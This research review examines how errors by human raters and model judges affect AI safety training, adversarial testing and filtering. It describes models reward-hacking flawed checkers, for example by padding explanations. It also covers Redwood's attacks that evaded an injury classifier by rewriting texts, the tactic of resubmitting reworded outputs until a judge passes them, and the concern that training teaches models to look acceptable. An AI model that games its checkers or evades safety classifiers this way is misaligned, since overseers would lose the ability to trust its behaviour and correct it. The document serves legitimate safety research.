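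Before training, about 13% of the model's accepted answers were wrong. When each problem had its own accepted mistake, training cut this share to 2.5%, and the model reached 97% accuracy. When all 64 problems shared one mistake, the share averaged 16% after training, and accuracy was 84%. The ten runs with a shared mistake ranged from 2% to 56%, so the increase over the starting level is uncertain. The difference between separate and shared mistakes appeared at nearly every training speed tested.

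This happens because a model uses the same parameters for every prompt. If a wrong answer is accepted on only one problem, training on the other 63 discourages that answer everywhere, but nothing discourages an answer that is accepted on all of them. A judge that overlooks one fact about one chemical would therefore do less harm than a judge that is lenient toward any apologetic output, even if both wrongly pass the same number of outputs in a test.

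Li and colleagues suggest that this could explain why some researchers find flawed checkers harmless and others find them destructive. Gupta and Joshi's survey reaches a similar conclusion from a wider range of evidence. In one study they cite, incomplete software tests raised a model's training reward by more than eight points without affecting its performance on new problems, apparently because the model could not find a general way to exploit the gaps. In another, a language model judge tended to approve generic opening phrases, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became little more than one such phrase.

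### Better models, harder verdicts

A judge's error rates also depend on the model it is judging. As noted earlier, one model judge caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. If its false-alarm rate stayed at 10%, its J would fall from 0.58 to 0.07. The false-alarm rate may change too. Gupta and Joshi report that the same judge rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% to the hardest quarter. J could therefore be below 0 when the judge assesses a strong model on hard problems.

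That study compared fixed sets of answers from different models, not one model as it trained. The survey also includes an example from training, in which a weak judge rewarded medical answers for meeting written criteria. As training went on, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet rose from 39% to 65%. A strong judge produced no such trend.

Training itself causes part of the decline in an overseer's accuracy. Training on its verdicts removes the failures it can see, so the failures that remain are increasingly those it misses. This happens even if the model becomes no more capable, and a capable model adds to the problem by making subtler mistakes. A developer who measures the overseer's error rate on last month's outputs will therefore probably underestimate its error rate on current ones.

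### Closer to safety verdicts

Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most tasks were mathematical. Safety training may be more tolerant of random errors than maths training, because a chatbot can nearly always give an acceptable answer by refusing, and most chatbots have already learned to refuse. But raters may not even agree on what counts as unsafe, whereas a maths problem usually has one right answer.

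*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test closer to safety work. A model had to explain why a security policy had allowed or blocked an action, such as an AI agent's use of a tool. The policies were computer programs with 124,416 possible situations, so the researchers could calculate exactly which facts had determined each decision. They scored the model's explanations from 0 to 1 by how well the facts cited matched the calculated ones.

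Before training, the model scored 0.731. After 150 steps with exact rewards, its average was 0.871. The researchers then repeated the training with flawed checkers:

- A lenient checker asked only whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision. It reported a score of 0.940, but the true score fell to 0.667, because the model had learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant facts.
- A checker that looked only at whether the model named the right decision gave nearly every answer full marks. In 137 of the 150 steps the model had nothing to learn from, and its true score ended at 0.714.
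- A language model judge did no harm, and the model did about as well as with exact rewards.

Before training, the researchers also measured how often each checker rated the worse of two explanations higher, counting a tie as half. For yes-or-no verdicts on one acceptable and one unacceptable output, this figure is (1 − J) / 2. It was 0.504 for the checker that checked only the decision, which is no better than chance, and 0.208 for the lenient one. The damage generally grew with this figure, and grew 2.3 times as steeply for lenient checkers as for strict ones. Repeat runs confirmed that the lenient checker did harm, but the amount varied. The test had an exact standard, which safety verdicts seldom have.

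In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini labelled the responses used to clean a training set. It agreed with people on 93% of 200 responses, half of which it had called safe. The totals imply that people found 13 unsafe responses among the 100 it had passed and only one safe response among the 100 it had flagged, so nearly all its mistakes were false passes. Whether 13 false passes would do much harm depends on whether they share a feature that a model could learn, which can't be determined from the agreement rate.

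Random errors, like disagreement between judges, matter less when a developer is only comparing models. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety test covering several countries, simulated 1,000 sets of random labelling errors, and the ranking of the models barely changed. Its researchers caution that this does not rule out systematic bias.

### Will a capable model learn its raters' errors?

Some alignment researchers argue that training on human verdicts is bound to fail for very capable systems, because raters will sometimes give wrong verdicts and a capable model will learn to predict what raters approve of rather than what they intended. Suppose raters are systematically wrong on 5% of prompts. A model that always does the right thing wins approval 95% of the time, while a model that predicts the raters' verdicts, errors included, wins it every time. Training therefore favours the second model,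 and more capable models can predict the errors better.

According to the same argument, the worst errors come from people not understanding what they should be asking for. For example, nobody can yet say precisely what corrigibility is. A model trained on confused verdicts about corrigibility would look corrigible to the people who gave them, so testing and retraining the model would not help. Developers would in effect have to get corrigibility right on the first attempt. The problem hardly arises for mathematical proofs, which a computer can check with almost no error.

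Others reply that a model doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. If its early uses resemble its training, a roughly corrigible model may behave well enough for people to test it, find its faults and correct them, perhaps with the model's help. The two sides disagree mainly about whether this process can fix the errors that matter.

The experiments support parts of both positions. A model can't predict random errors, so the argument applies only to systematic ones. Egashira and colleagues' models learned a checker's errors and did worse at the task as a result, but only when the errors were consistent and the models came across them, which some never did. The errors were also simple and deliberately planted, unlike misconceptions shared by a whole group of raters.

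Moya and colleagues' proof supports the claim that collecting more verdicts of the same kind cannot expose their errors. It is also compatible with the reply, because reliable checks on some outputs can expose those errors. The checks must come from someone who doesn't share the raters' misconception. For an error in maths, an answer key is enough. For deception or corrigibility, the checker would have to understand the model's behaviour better than the original overseer did, which is why Christiano wanted an overseer significantly smarter than the model.

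## What happens to verdict errors when an adversary searches for failures?

Raters see more ambiguous outputs when an adversary searches for failures, and an adversary that can keep trying will eventually benefit from a rater's mistake. When Redwood Research attacked its own safety classifier in 2022, labellers disagreed on 0.4% of ordinary outputs and 10% of outputs from the attacks, though part of that gap exists because the attacks produced more failures. Searching also has a large benefit, because without it real failures can be so rare that nearly every flag is a false alarm.

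### Injuries as a stand-in for catastrophe

Christiano suggested the Redwood project, which comes closer than most work to testing his plan. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used an injury in a story as a stand-in for a catastrophe. One language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote the next. A smaller model, the classifier, estimated the chance that someone was injured in the new sentence. The system generated sentences until the classifier accepted one, up to a limit of 100 tries.

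Human verdicts defined what counted as an injury. Under the labellers' rule, a sentence was injurious if its most natural reading introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an earlier injury was worse than the reader would have expected. The harm had to be at least as bad as a cut or a bruise and had to start by the end of the sentence. Illness and death also counted. A longer document covered edge cases.

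More than 100 people labelled examples, but 25 of them supplied over 95% of the labels. All labellers first had to match the staff's verdicts on ten sample texts. They could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure", and the classifier learned to treat "unsure" as "yes". The team collected only one label for 89% of the training examples.

### Three rounds of attack

The team first trained a classifier on 166,210 labelled examples from stories, then attacked it in three ways, adding the results to the training data each time:

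- Contractors wrote texts from scratch while watching the classifier's score. They could submit a text once the score fell below 5%, provided they believed it described an injury.
- GPT-3 paraphrased those texts, and the team kept the paraphrases that the classifier still passed.
- Contractors rewrote injurious texts with a tool that highlighted influential words and listed replacements that would lower the score.

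Labellers then judged the results:

| Attack | Examples | Labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Written from scratch | 1,492 | 46% |
| Paraphrases | 12,514 | 21% |
| Rewrites with the tool, for training | 4,904 | 62% |
| Rewrites with the tool, for testing | 1,584 | 84% |

The contractors believed that every text they wrote from scratch described an injury, but the labellers confirmed fewer than half. The contractors may have judged their own work too generously. At the start of the third round, labellers answered "yes" to 40% of the rewrites, "unsure" to 30% and "no" to 30%. After the team showed contractors some of these verdicts, the results improved to 70% "yes", 20% "unsure" and 10% "no".

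A text can lose its meaning during rewriting. One example began with a character expecting to search over a hundred bodies in a building, and the classifier put the chance of injury at 67%. After 23 minutes of substitutions, the score was 0.2%, but the character was now ready to go tearing around "like a hundred mummified rotting bodies", which doesn't clearly describe an injury.

### How often labellers disagreed

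Two people labelled every test example, and a more trusted auditor settled their disagreements.

| | Ordinary completions | Attackers' rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled injurious | 2.4% | 84% |
| Two labellers disagreed | 0.39% | 10.2% |
| Kappa implied by these figures | 0.92 | 0.62 |

The kappas are estimates that assume each labeller flagged texts at the same rate as the final labels. The researchers counted 351 disagreements on rewrites. At a 10.2% disagreement rate, that implies about 3,440 texts, but the test set has only 1,584, so the two percentages for rewrites may describe slightly different batches.

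The 26-fold rise in disagreement overstates how much harder the rewrites were to judge. Most ordinary completions contain nothing like an injury, so labellers have nothing to disagree about. If the auditor ruled half of the 391 disputed ordinary completions injurious, the labellers disagreed on 8% of injurious completions and 0.2% of harmless ones. At those rates, they would disagree on 6.7% of a batch that is 84% injurious. The larger share of injuries could therefore explain most of the rise, or all of it if the auditor ruled three quarters of the disputed ordinary completions injurious.

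Other evidence suggests that the attacks did shift towards borderline cases. For each classifier, one researcher rated ten rewrites that had fooled it, scoring how severe and how likely the injury was from 1 to 10 without knowing which classifier each rewrite had fooled. The rewrites averaged 6.0 for the original classifier and 4.6 for the final one, which was trained on all three attacks, with a margin of error of about 1.1 points on each average. In the worst text that fooled the original classifier, a man turns out to have only one hand left, and in the worst that fooled the final one, a woman's father is said to be in the afterlife.

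The average time contractors needed to find a failure also rose. In the conference version of the paper, Ziegler and colleagues report an increase from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. These times depend on the labels, because an attack counted only if labellers agreed that it described an injury. Because of a mix-up with the labelling company, the test labels had no "unsure" option, and many borderline rewrites were labelled "yes". If labellers had had that option, each confirmed failure would probably have taken longer to find.

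Ziegler, posting as dmz (2022), later wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the project had fallen well short of its aim. Using the same tool, a colleague took about 40 minutes to produce a text in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier put the chance of injury at 0.1%. Ziegler blamed the contractors' instructions for the lack of such examples in training. The contractors had to push the score as low as possible while still describing an injury, so they kept to borderline cases. He also suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the attacks. The contractors reused a few simple tactics, and the team had retrained the classifier only once while collecting rewrites for training.

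### Two misses in 100,000

The project's best-known result is an estimate that the whole system would let an injurious completion through about 0.003% of the time, compared with 2.4% without a filter. The estimate is based on a sample of 100,033 ordinary completions, in which the original classifier missed only 2 of the 2,447 injurious ones. After all three rounds of attack, the classifier again missed 2, and the estimate was 0.002%. The difference between the two estimates is not meaningful because each is based on so few misses.

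The low rate came from a strict threshold rather than adversarial training, since the original classifier had already achieved it. In these final tests, each classifier passed a sentence only if it put the chance of injury below about 0.2%, whereas attackers during training had only needed a score below 5%. The stricter threshold rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, yet readers liked the filtered stories almost as much as unfiltered ones. A story can continue in many ways, however, and Ziegler said in the AXRP interview that such caution would probably reduce quality more in a task with less freedom.

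The original classifier and its three successors together missed four different completions, only one of which the researchers considered clearly injurious. In that one, a character says she won't die forgotten and adds, "Not like Alex." In the second, a character hears that he "didn't look so good", which could refer to an injury or to a night of drinking. In the third, someone has to stay for a couple of nights, perhaps because a wound is worse than it seemed. The fourth mentions remembering a past life, which technically implies a death, and all four classifiers missed it.

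At this level of reliability, errors in the labels can outnumber the misses they are used to count. If the auditor wrongly cleared four of the 391 disputed completions, and the original classifier also passed those four, the classifier's true number of misses was six, not two. If a past life doesn't count as an injury, the number was one. Ziegler said in the interview that the definition of injury had been too broad. He would now test against a narrow definition of failure and train against a wider one, to leave a margin of safety.

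### Why the search ends near the line

An attacker needs an output that the classifier passes but a person flags. A good classifier catches the blatant failures, so most of the failures it misses are borderline cases, where people's verdicts are least consistent.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 unacceptable outputs, 900 are blatant and 100 are borderline. If labellers disagree on 1% of the blatant ones and 30% of the borderline ones, they disagree on 3.9% overall. A classifier that misses 0.1% of the blatant outputs and half of the borderline ones would let through about 51, nearly all borderline. Labellers would disagree on 29% of those, even though their standards haven't changed. The same selection may help explain the modest agreement in *Paved with True Intents*, which used prompts that a strong classifier had misclassified.

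The exploding-eyes example shows that blatant failures can survive too. A search that stops at the first success tends to miss blatant failures when borderline ones are easier to find.

An attack can also appear to succeed because the overseer is wrong. An adversary that looks for outputs the overseer flags will find both the model's failures and the overseer's false alarms. Ziegler and colleagues had a version of this problem when they tried to automate their search. They trained two classifiers on somewhat different data and rewarded a language model for writing texts on which the two disagreed sharply. Often one classifier had flagged a harmless text, so the search had not found a missed injury.

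In Liu and colleagues' training loop, the attacker and the defender can both learn to exploit the judge's errors, because the attacker benefits from false alarms and the defender from false passes.

### When nearly every flag is false

Adversarial search is still worth having, because raters who judge a random sample of a good model's outputs see almost no failures. Suppose 1 output in 10,000 is unacceptable, and an overseer flags 1% of acceptable outputs and passes 10% of unacceptable ones. In a million outputs, its verdicts come out like this:

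| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | 90 | 10 |
| Acceptable | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flags, or 0.9%, are real failures, even though this overseer has an excellent Youden's index of 0.89. Training on these verdicts would penalise 111 acceptable outputs for every unacceptable one. If the false alarms share a feature, the model gets far more practice at avoiding that feature than at avoiding failures. For half the flags to be real failures, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 11,000.

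Redwood's labellers were more careful than this imaginary overseer, but they would still have struggled to separate real injuries from false alarms. If false alarms caused half of their disagreements on ordinary completions, each labeller wrongly flagged about 0.1% of harmless completions. At that rate, a labeller reviewing a million sentences from the filtered system would raise about 1,000 false alarms. Those sentences would contain only about 30 injuries, so about 3% of the labeller's flags would be correct. The true share could be higher because the classifier has already removed many harmless sentences that might confuse a person, or lower if the labeller's standards or attention shifted as injuries became rare.

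A good adversary removes most of this problem. If half the outputs it finds are unacceptable, 99% of the hypothetical overseer's flags on them are real. Even if these cases are hard enough to raise the false-alarm rate to 20% and the false-pass rate to 30%, 78% of the flags are real, so harder cases are worth the extra errors when the goal is to find failures.

But the adversary needs a way to recognise failures other than the overseer's verdict. Redwood's contractors recognised them by reading what they wrote. An automated adversary that tries 10,000 random prompts and keeps whatever the overseer flags will collect about 100 false alarms and one real failure.

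### Trying again until it works

Suppose a judge wrongly passes a certain kind of dangerous answer 5% of the time, and each verdict is independent of the last. An attacker who submits one such answer has a 5% chance of success. Over 20 tries, the chance of at least one false pass is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

or 64%, and over 90 tries it is 99%.

This calculation assumes that the judge's error is drawn anew on each attempt. If a judge always gives the same verdict on the same text, an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting it and has to reword it. When the judge's mistakes depend on wording, each new version is another chance to get a wrong verdict. Once a version works, it will work every time the attacker uses it.

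A system can make repeated tries even without an attacker. As Ziegler explained in the interview, a filter that draws sentences until one passes gives the classifier more chances to err on some prompts than on others. For example, if 95% of possible next sentences in a battle scene describe an injury, and the classifier passes 5% of those and 75% of harmless ones, the system will draw about 12 sentences to get one that passes, and there is a 56% chance that this sentence describes an injury. In a calmer scene, where 2.4% of possible sentences describe an injury, the chance is 0.2%.

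For this reason, the team weighted the prompts when estimating the share of passed sentences that were injurious. They sampled 100 possible sentences for each prompt to see how often the classifier passed one, then gave more weight to prompts where it seldom did. Some prompts counted up to 100 times as much as others, so a single missed injury on a heavily weighted prompt could greatly raise the estimated failure rate. This is another reason to treat 0.003% as approximate.

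Random errors in verdicts can discourage exploitation during training but help an attacker who can try repeatedly. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, models stopped exploiting an error when the checker made it only half the time, because training responds to the average reward. An attacker who needs just one pass benefits from the most lenient verdict across all tries. A judge's noise may therefore be fairly harmless when a developer uses the judge to train a model, but dangerous when the developer uses the same judge to filter the model's outputs.

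### Random errors and malicious ones

Learning theorists have shown that if chance alone decides which labels are wrong, many learning methods can reach any desired accuracy as long as the error rate stays below one half (*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, 2025). They need more data as the rate approaches one half.

Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, gave the errors to an adversary. With probability β, it replaces a training example with anything it likes. It has unlimited computing power and knows both the correct rule and the learner's internal state. The learner must find a rule whose false-pass rate and false-alarm rate are both below a target ε. Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee this unless

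β < ε / (1 + ε)

For a target error rate of 10%, the adversary must control less than 9.1% of the examples, and for a target of 1%, less than 0.99%. The tolerable share of bad examples is therefore roughly equal to the target error rate.

The proof constructs two rules that the learner cannot tell apart. In a safety setting, both rules might flag threats and pass greetings, but rule A flags advice about weapons and passes advice about drugs, while rule B does the reverse.

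- If A is correct, 1,000 honest flags might cover 900 threats and 100 answers about weapons. The adversary adds 100 false flags on answers about drugs.
- If B is correct, the honest flags cover 900 threats and 100 answers about drugs. The adversary adds 100 false flags on answers about weapons.

The flagged examples are identical in both cases, and the adversary can make the passed examples match in the same way. The adversary supplied 100 of the 1,100 flags (9.1%). More data or computing power can't help the learner, and if it guesses the wrong rule, both of its error rates are 10%.

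The theorem holds under a weak condition on the possible rules: some pair must each flag a case the other passes, as A and B do, and must also agree on at least one case to flag and one to pass. But it describes the worst case, in which the learner has to succeed whatever the mix of examples, and the adversary can invent entire examples, including some that would never occur naturally. Raters normally mislabel genuine outputs instead.

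The limit remains even if the adversary can change only labels. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) considers an adversary that can change any fraction η of the labels. A learner that must give a fixed verdict on each case can't guarantee an error rate below 2η, while one that can answer at random can get down to about η. Randomness also halves the lowest achievable error in Kearns and Li's setting. In the example, a learner that randomly flags half of the answers about weapons and half of those about drugs has an error rate of 5%, whichever rule is correct.

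Safety training has another option, because developers usually mind false passes more than false alarms. A learner that flags both disputed topics has no false passes under either rule, but it has a 10% false-alarm rate. Redwood made a similar trade-off with its strict threshold.

A learner can tolerate high rates of random label errors only if it sees both flagged and unflagged examples. Kearns and Li proved that, for nearly any set of rules, a learner shown only flagged examples can't tolerate even random label errors above the same limit of ε / (1 + ε). A developer who trained a classifier only on failures an adversary found would lose most of the usual tolerance for random errors.

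Verdict errors in adversarial training probably fall between the random and malicious models of noise. Labellers don't make mistakes in order to mislead a classifier, but an adversary that chooses what they see can show them the topics where they are consistently wrong. Collecting more verdicts on those topics will repeat the error.

### Mislabelled examples as weak spots

Random label errors can help an attacker in another way if a model memorises them. Neural networks often fit every label in their training data, including the wrong ones, and still do well on new examples. Each memorised mistake makes the model wrong in only a small region of possible inputs. Ordinary inputs rarely fall there, but an attacker can search for those regions.

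In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) proved that with enough data, fitting wrong labels makes a model vulnerable to attack on almost every input. They assume that inputs fall into clusters, that each cluster has a fair share of the data and only one correct label, and that the model fits every training label. As the dataset grows, every cluster eventually contains a mislabelled example, which an attacker can reach from any input in the cluster with a small change. With 100 equal clusters and 1% of labels wrong, about 76,000 examples are enough to make it 95% likely that every cluster contains one. The model may still be accurate on ordinary inputs.

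In image experiments, the same researchers found that networks trained on noisier labels were easier to fool. With adversarial training, which in this field usually means training on slightly altered images, the networks did not learn some of the wrong labels. They also failed to learn some unusual but correct examples, because the method could not distinguish a rare breed of dog from a cat mislabelled as a dog. A safety classifier that ignored outliers could similarly discard rare, genuine failures along with labellers' mistakes.

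The theory doesn't yet explain the size of the effect. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, proved a version without the assumptions about clusters, but for small images of handwritten digits it may require more than 10⁷⁸⁴ training examples, whereas networks become vulnerable with 50,000. They also found that human labelling mistakes do less damage than random mistakes at the same rate. This may be because people mostly err on ambiguous cases, while random errors also fall among clear ones.

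Memorised labelling mistakes can't explain the weaknesses of Redwood's classifier, because it hardly learned its attackers' examples. Ziegler wrote in a retrospective that it gave more than 99% of the rewrites held back from training a chance of injury below 50%. He thought the model was too small to learn much from about 6,000 examples. A larger judge that could memorise every label would be more exposed to the problem Sanyal and colleagues describe.

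### Does training on verdicts hide bad behaviour?

Hubinger's scheme uses the overseer's verdict as a penalty during training. Critics worry that this could hide the behaviour it should remove. If training would otherwise produce a model with bad aims, the penalty might give the model better aims, or it might only teach the model to look acceptable. In the second case, the problem would be harder to detect, because training would already have taught the model to pass the test that could have exposed it.

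Hubinger agrees that this is one of the main concerns, but replies that the verdicts have to work only before a model becomes deceptive, when nothing is actively trying to fool the overseer. Training could still fit the quirks of the verdicts, but he considers this an ordinary overfitting problem and expects it to be solvable. He hopes the overseer can enforce a condition that is easy to check and rules out deception, such as myopia, which roughly means that a model cares only about its current task and not about later consequences.

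Overfitting can do serious damage even when a model isn't trying to deceive its overseer, though Hubinger is right that such a model is easier to oversee. Egashira and colleagues' models had no such aim, yet rewarding one word linked to programming destroyed their ability to do arithmetic. If Redwood's classifier learned the style of the attacks instead of the rule about injuries, it also overfitted, which left it vulnerable to blatant failures in a different style.

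His reply therefore depends on finding a condition that overseers seldom misjudge, even in cases an adversary has picked. Redwood chose injuries partly because people without special training can recognise them, but its labellers still disagreed on a tenth of the rewrites. Myopia may be harder to judge because it concerns a model's reasons as well as its words. A myopic model and one waiting for a later opportunity could give identical answers throughout training, so an overseer who saw only the answers would have to give both models the same verdicts.

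## Which remedies make verdicts steadier, and what do they cost?

Taking the majority of several verdicts removes most random error but not the mistakes the verdicts share, and it costs a few times as much as a single verdict. Remedies for other errors have larger drawbacks. Making raters stricter reduces false passes but increases false alarms, and making them more lenient does the opposite. Consistency training can teach a judge to repeat its mistakes, and corrections for known error rates fail when a model can exploit the errors. Testing any of these remedies requires a sample with enough real failures, which random sampling seldom provides.

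### Five votes and a floor

Suppose each vote is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of five is wrong only if at least three votes are:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086

or 0.86%. Now suppose that all the voters share a mistake on 5% of outputs and err independently on the rest. One vote is then wrong 14.5% of the time, five votes 5.8% and eleven votes 5.03%. No number of votes gets below 5%, and the first five achieve nearly all of the possible gain.

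The developer also decides how many votes it takes to flag an output. For five independent votes that each pass 10% of unacceptable outputs and flag 10% of acceptable ones, the choice looks like this:

| Rule | False-pass rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if any vote is a flag | 0.001% | 41% |
| Flag if most votes are flags | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| Flag only if all five are flags | 41% | 0.001% |

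Voting can also make an error easier for a model to learn. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, models collapsed when the checker always passed answers containing the programming word, but not when it passed them 80% of the time. A majority of five such verdicts, if they were independent, would pass those answers 94% of the time. The developer can avoid this by using the share of passing votes as the reward, which keeps the average reward for those answers at 0.8 and reduces only its random variation.

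### A veto for lenient judges

AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a veto rule for panels that lean towards approval, which treats an output as invalid if at least 4 of 14 judges object. The veto reduced the worst error in estimating the share of a model's outputs that were valid to 2.8%, from 14.8% with majority voting. A statistical correction based on about 200 hours of human labelling reduced it to 1.2%.

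Those are errors in a total, where false alarms can cancel false passes. Training uses individual verdicts, and for these the underlying paper, *Beyond Consensus* (2025), reports less encouraging results. The 14 judges unanimously passed 26% of the invalid outputs, so no voting rule could have caught those. They unanimously passed only about 58% of the valid ones. A developer who flagged every output that any judge objected to would therefore flag about 42% of the valid outputs and still miss 26% of the invalid ones, for a Youden's index of about 0.32.

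### Discounting judges that err together

A panel of nine judges can be worth only about two independent votes, as Kohli found, so counting each vote equally overstates the evidence. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, describe a way to discount the overlap. Let Jⱼ be 1 if judge j flags an output and 0 if not. The panel flags the output if

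b + Σ aⱼJⱼ + Σ bⱼₖJⱼJₖ ≥ 0

The weight aⱼ depends on how informative judge j's flags are, and bⱼₖ adjusts the total when judges j and k flag together. A simpler version drops the bⱼₖ terms and discounts overlap through the weights instead. The method needs no human labels. It estimates the right answer for each item from the votes, uses those answers to estimate the judges' reliability and overlap, and repeats.

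The researchers also prove that ordinary voting can fail however large the panel is. In their most extreme example, every judge flags half of all acceptable outputs and half of all unacceptable ones, so a single vote gives no information about which kind an output is. But the judges' votes are scattered on acceptable outputs, while on unacceptable ones most judges vote the same way, whether to flag or to pass. Adding up the votes therefore does no better than chance, but a method based on how strongly the judges agree is almost always right once the panel is large. A second proof covers judges that are each better than chance.

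With ten judges, the method identified relevant search results with 91.2% accuracy, compared with 82.0% for a weighted vote. It identified good summaries with 80.6% accuracy, compared with 73.7% for the vote. In an earlier version of the paper, the method learned from 1,000 to 3,000 unlabelled items per task, which a developer running a judge at scale would already have.

The method can't help when every judge makes the same mistake, because the votes then look like a correct unanimous verdict. Such mistakes seem to be common. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated most of the sampled errors of Jev, the commercial judge that returns only a probability. Doctors had been unanimous on 11 of the 12 sampled medical-advice cases that Jev got wrong, so few of them were close calls. Kohli also found that established methods of combining votes closed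 at most 11% of the gap between his panel and independent judges, even with access to the correct answers.

*From Many Voices to One* adds an adjustment for features that sway several judges at once, such as answer length. According to Gupta and Joshi, this method beat majority voting on most benchmarks, but nobody has tested it in training.

### Fewer false alarms at MagicSchool

MagicSchool sells AI tools to schools and uses model judges to look for faults in its products' answers. By 2026 the judges were swamping its analysts. A second model re-examined 140,000 failures from six months of verdicts and did not confirm 94% of them. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, describe how the company changed 21 of its evaluators, each of which looks for one kind of fault:

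- Most evaluators now run the same judge three to five times and raise a flag only if every run does. The software stops at the first pass, so a typical answer costs little more than a single run. Split verdicts go into a separate record.
- The team chose a judge model for each evaluator, such as GPT-5.4 for checking mathematics.
- The team softened many of the instructions. The rule against flattery had been triggered by any three phrases of praise close together. The new one requires a clear violation that dominates the response.

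The team tested the evaluators on 2,482 synthetic cases. Before the changes, the evaluators raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were correct. Afterwards they raised 88, of which 43 were correct, so precision rose from 0.6% to 48.9%. After the changes, the evaluators also caught all 570 egregious failures in a second synthetic set. The least successful evaluator had previously caught 73% of its cases.

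The team tuned the evaluators on the same 2,482 cases, so the improvement may be smaller on new ones. It also didn't test the three changes separately, so the effect of repeated runs is unclear. Repeated runs can't explain all of the improvement, because five evaluators use a single run. One of those five, which checks whether an answer suits the student's reading level, went from flagging 11.3% of the cases to flagging none. That drop must have come from the new instructions and model.

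The egregious set is a much weaker test than an adversary would pose. The team designed its cases to be unmistakable and dropped the borderline ones. It also rejected any version of the most safety-critical evaluators that missed a case, so every version of those it kept had a perfect score. Some evaluators had only 12 cases, and catching all 12 is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 73.5%.

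*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) argues that a judge's agreement with any test set's labels is uninformative if something that uses only surface features could match them. A keyword filter, for example, might catch many egregious failures.

An adversary would look for failures that the judge catches only some of the time. If each run independently catches a disguised failure 70% of the time, all five runs catch it only 17% of the time. Rohlfs and colleagues accept these misses because the flags only guide later product changes, and they say that requiring all five runs to agree would be wrong for filtering messages as they arrive. The rule would also suit adversarial training poorly, since a model would earn almost full reward for a failure that the judge catches half the time.

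### Making a judge agree with itself

Liao and colleagues, who found that judges become more lenient when they see 57 rules at once, tried two ways of reducing the inconsistency. The first was to train the judge, Gemma 4 31B, which read the full list of rules and earned a reward when its overall verdict matched the one implied by the original model's answers about each rule alone. The share of new exchanges with inconsistent verdicts fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The trained judge changed 36.4% of its overall verdicts but only 3.7% of its verdicts on single rules. Its reasoning also grew from about 1,600 tokens to 2,200.

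This training teaches the judge to match its own earlier verdicts, whether or not they were right. False alarms add up over 57 separate calls, so the judge may learn to flag many acceptable exchanges. Liao and colleagues note that a developer could instead train the single-rule verdicts to match the verdict on the full list, and they want developers to make that choice openly.

The second approach changes the rules rather than the judge. In RuleForge, one model invents scenarios that the rules leave ambiguous, and another revises the rules to remove the ambiguity. The software measures ambiguity by how much the judge's verdicts vary across twelve approaches to interpretation, and it penalises revisions that stray from the original intent. The researchers ran it ten times and kept the two best sets of rules. On 500 new scenarios, these made verdicts consistent in 17.8% and 21.4% of cases and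 newly inconsistent in 4.0%.

Both rewritten sets state which rules take priority and which have exemptions. Those are decisions about what the developer wants, so the researchers say people should check any rules RuleForge produces. Rules also need rewriting only once, whereas checking each rule separately takes 57 calls for every output.

Neither result shows that the verdicts became more accurate, and consistent verdicts can still be very inaccurate. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges and found that judges could repeat their verdicts very reliably while strongly favouring answers because of their position on the page.

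### What should an "unsure" verdict count as?

Letting raters answer "unsure" spares them from guessing, but the developer must still decide how training should treat that answer. Suppose raters judge 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are unacceptable. They answer "unsure" on 60, including 10 of the unacceptable ones, and judge the other 940 correctly.

| "Unsure" counts as | Unacceptable outputs flagged | Acceptable outputs flagged |
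|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 10 of 20 | 0 of 980 |
| Unacceptable | 20 of 20 | 50 of 980 |
| Half a flag | 10 fully, 10 by half | 50 by half |
| Nothing (the output is left out) | 10 of 20 | 0 of 980 |

Redwood labeled doubtful cases as unsafe when it trained its injury classifier. In this example, doing so catches ten more failures but adds 50 false alarms, so it is worthwhile if a false pass does more than five times as much harm as a false alarm. That is probably true of instructions that could help someone build a weapon. For ordinary medical questions, the same choice could teach a model to refuse people who need an answer.

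Leaving out the doubtful outputs avoids rewarding the ten failures among them, but the model then learns nothing about borderline cases, where an adversary is likely to search. It can also remove a lot of data. *Paved with True Intents* dropped 11.4% of its annotations, mostly because annotators had marked the prompts for removal, for instance as nonsensical or too ambiguous.

Another option is to train on the spread of labels. If three out of five raters flag an output, its label becomes 0.6 instead of 1. A classifier trained this way learns to predict what share of raters would flag an output, and the developer can choose a threshold later. This requires several verdicts per output, and it doesn't reveal mistakes that all the raters share.

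The evidence that soft labels help training is indirect. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on maths problems in which a checker's approvals were right only 25 to 39% of the time. Using the approvals to weight answers in a vote improved on plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and test, but discarding every answer the checker rejected made training worse.

### Relabelling difficult cases

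Careful relabelling can correct old mistakes, but the gain may be modest. For *Paved with True Intents*, six students trained in language technology relabelled prompts that were hard for an automatic classifier. They practised on 30 shared prompts, then judged each prompt on a four-point scale and wrote a sentence about what the user was trying to achieve. They could not see the original labels.

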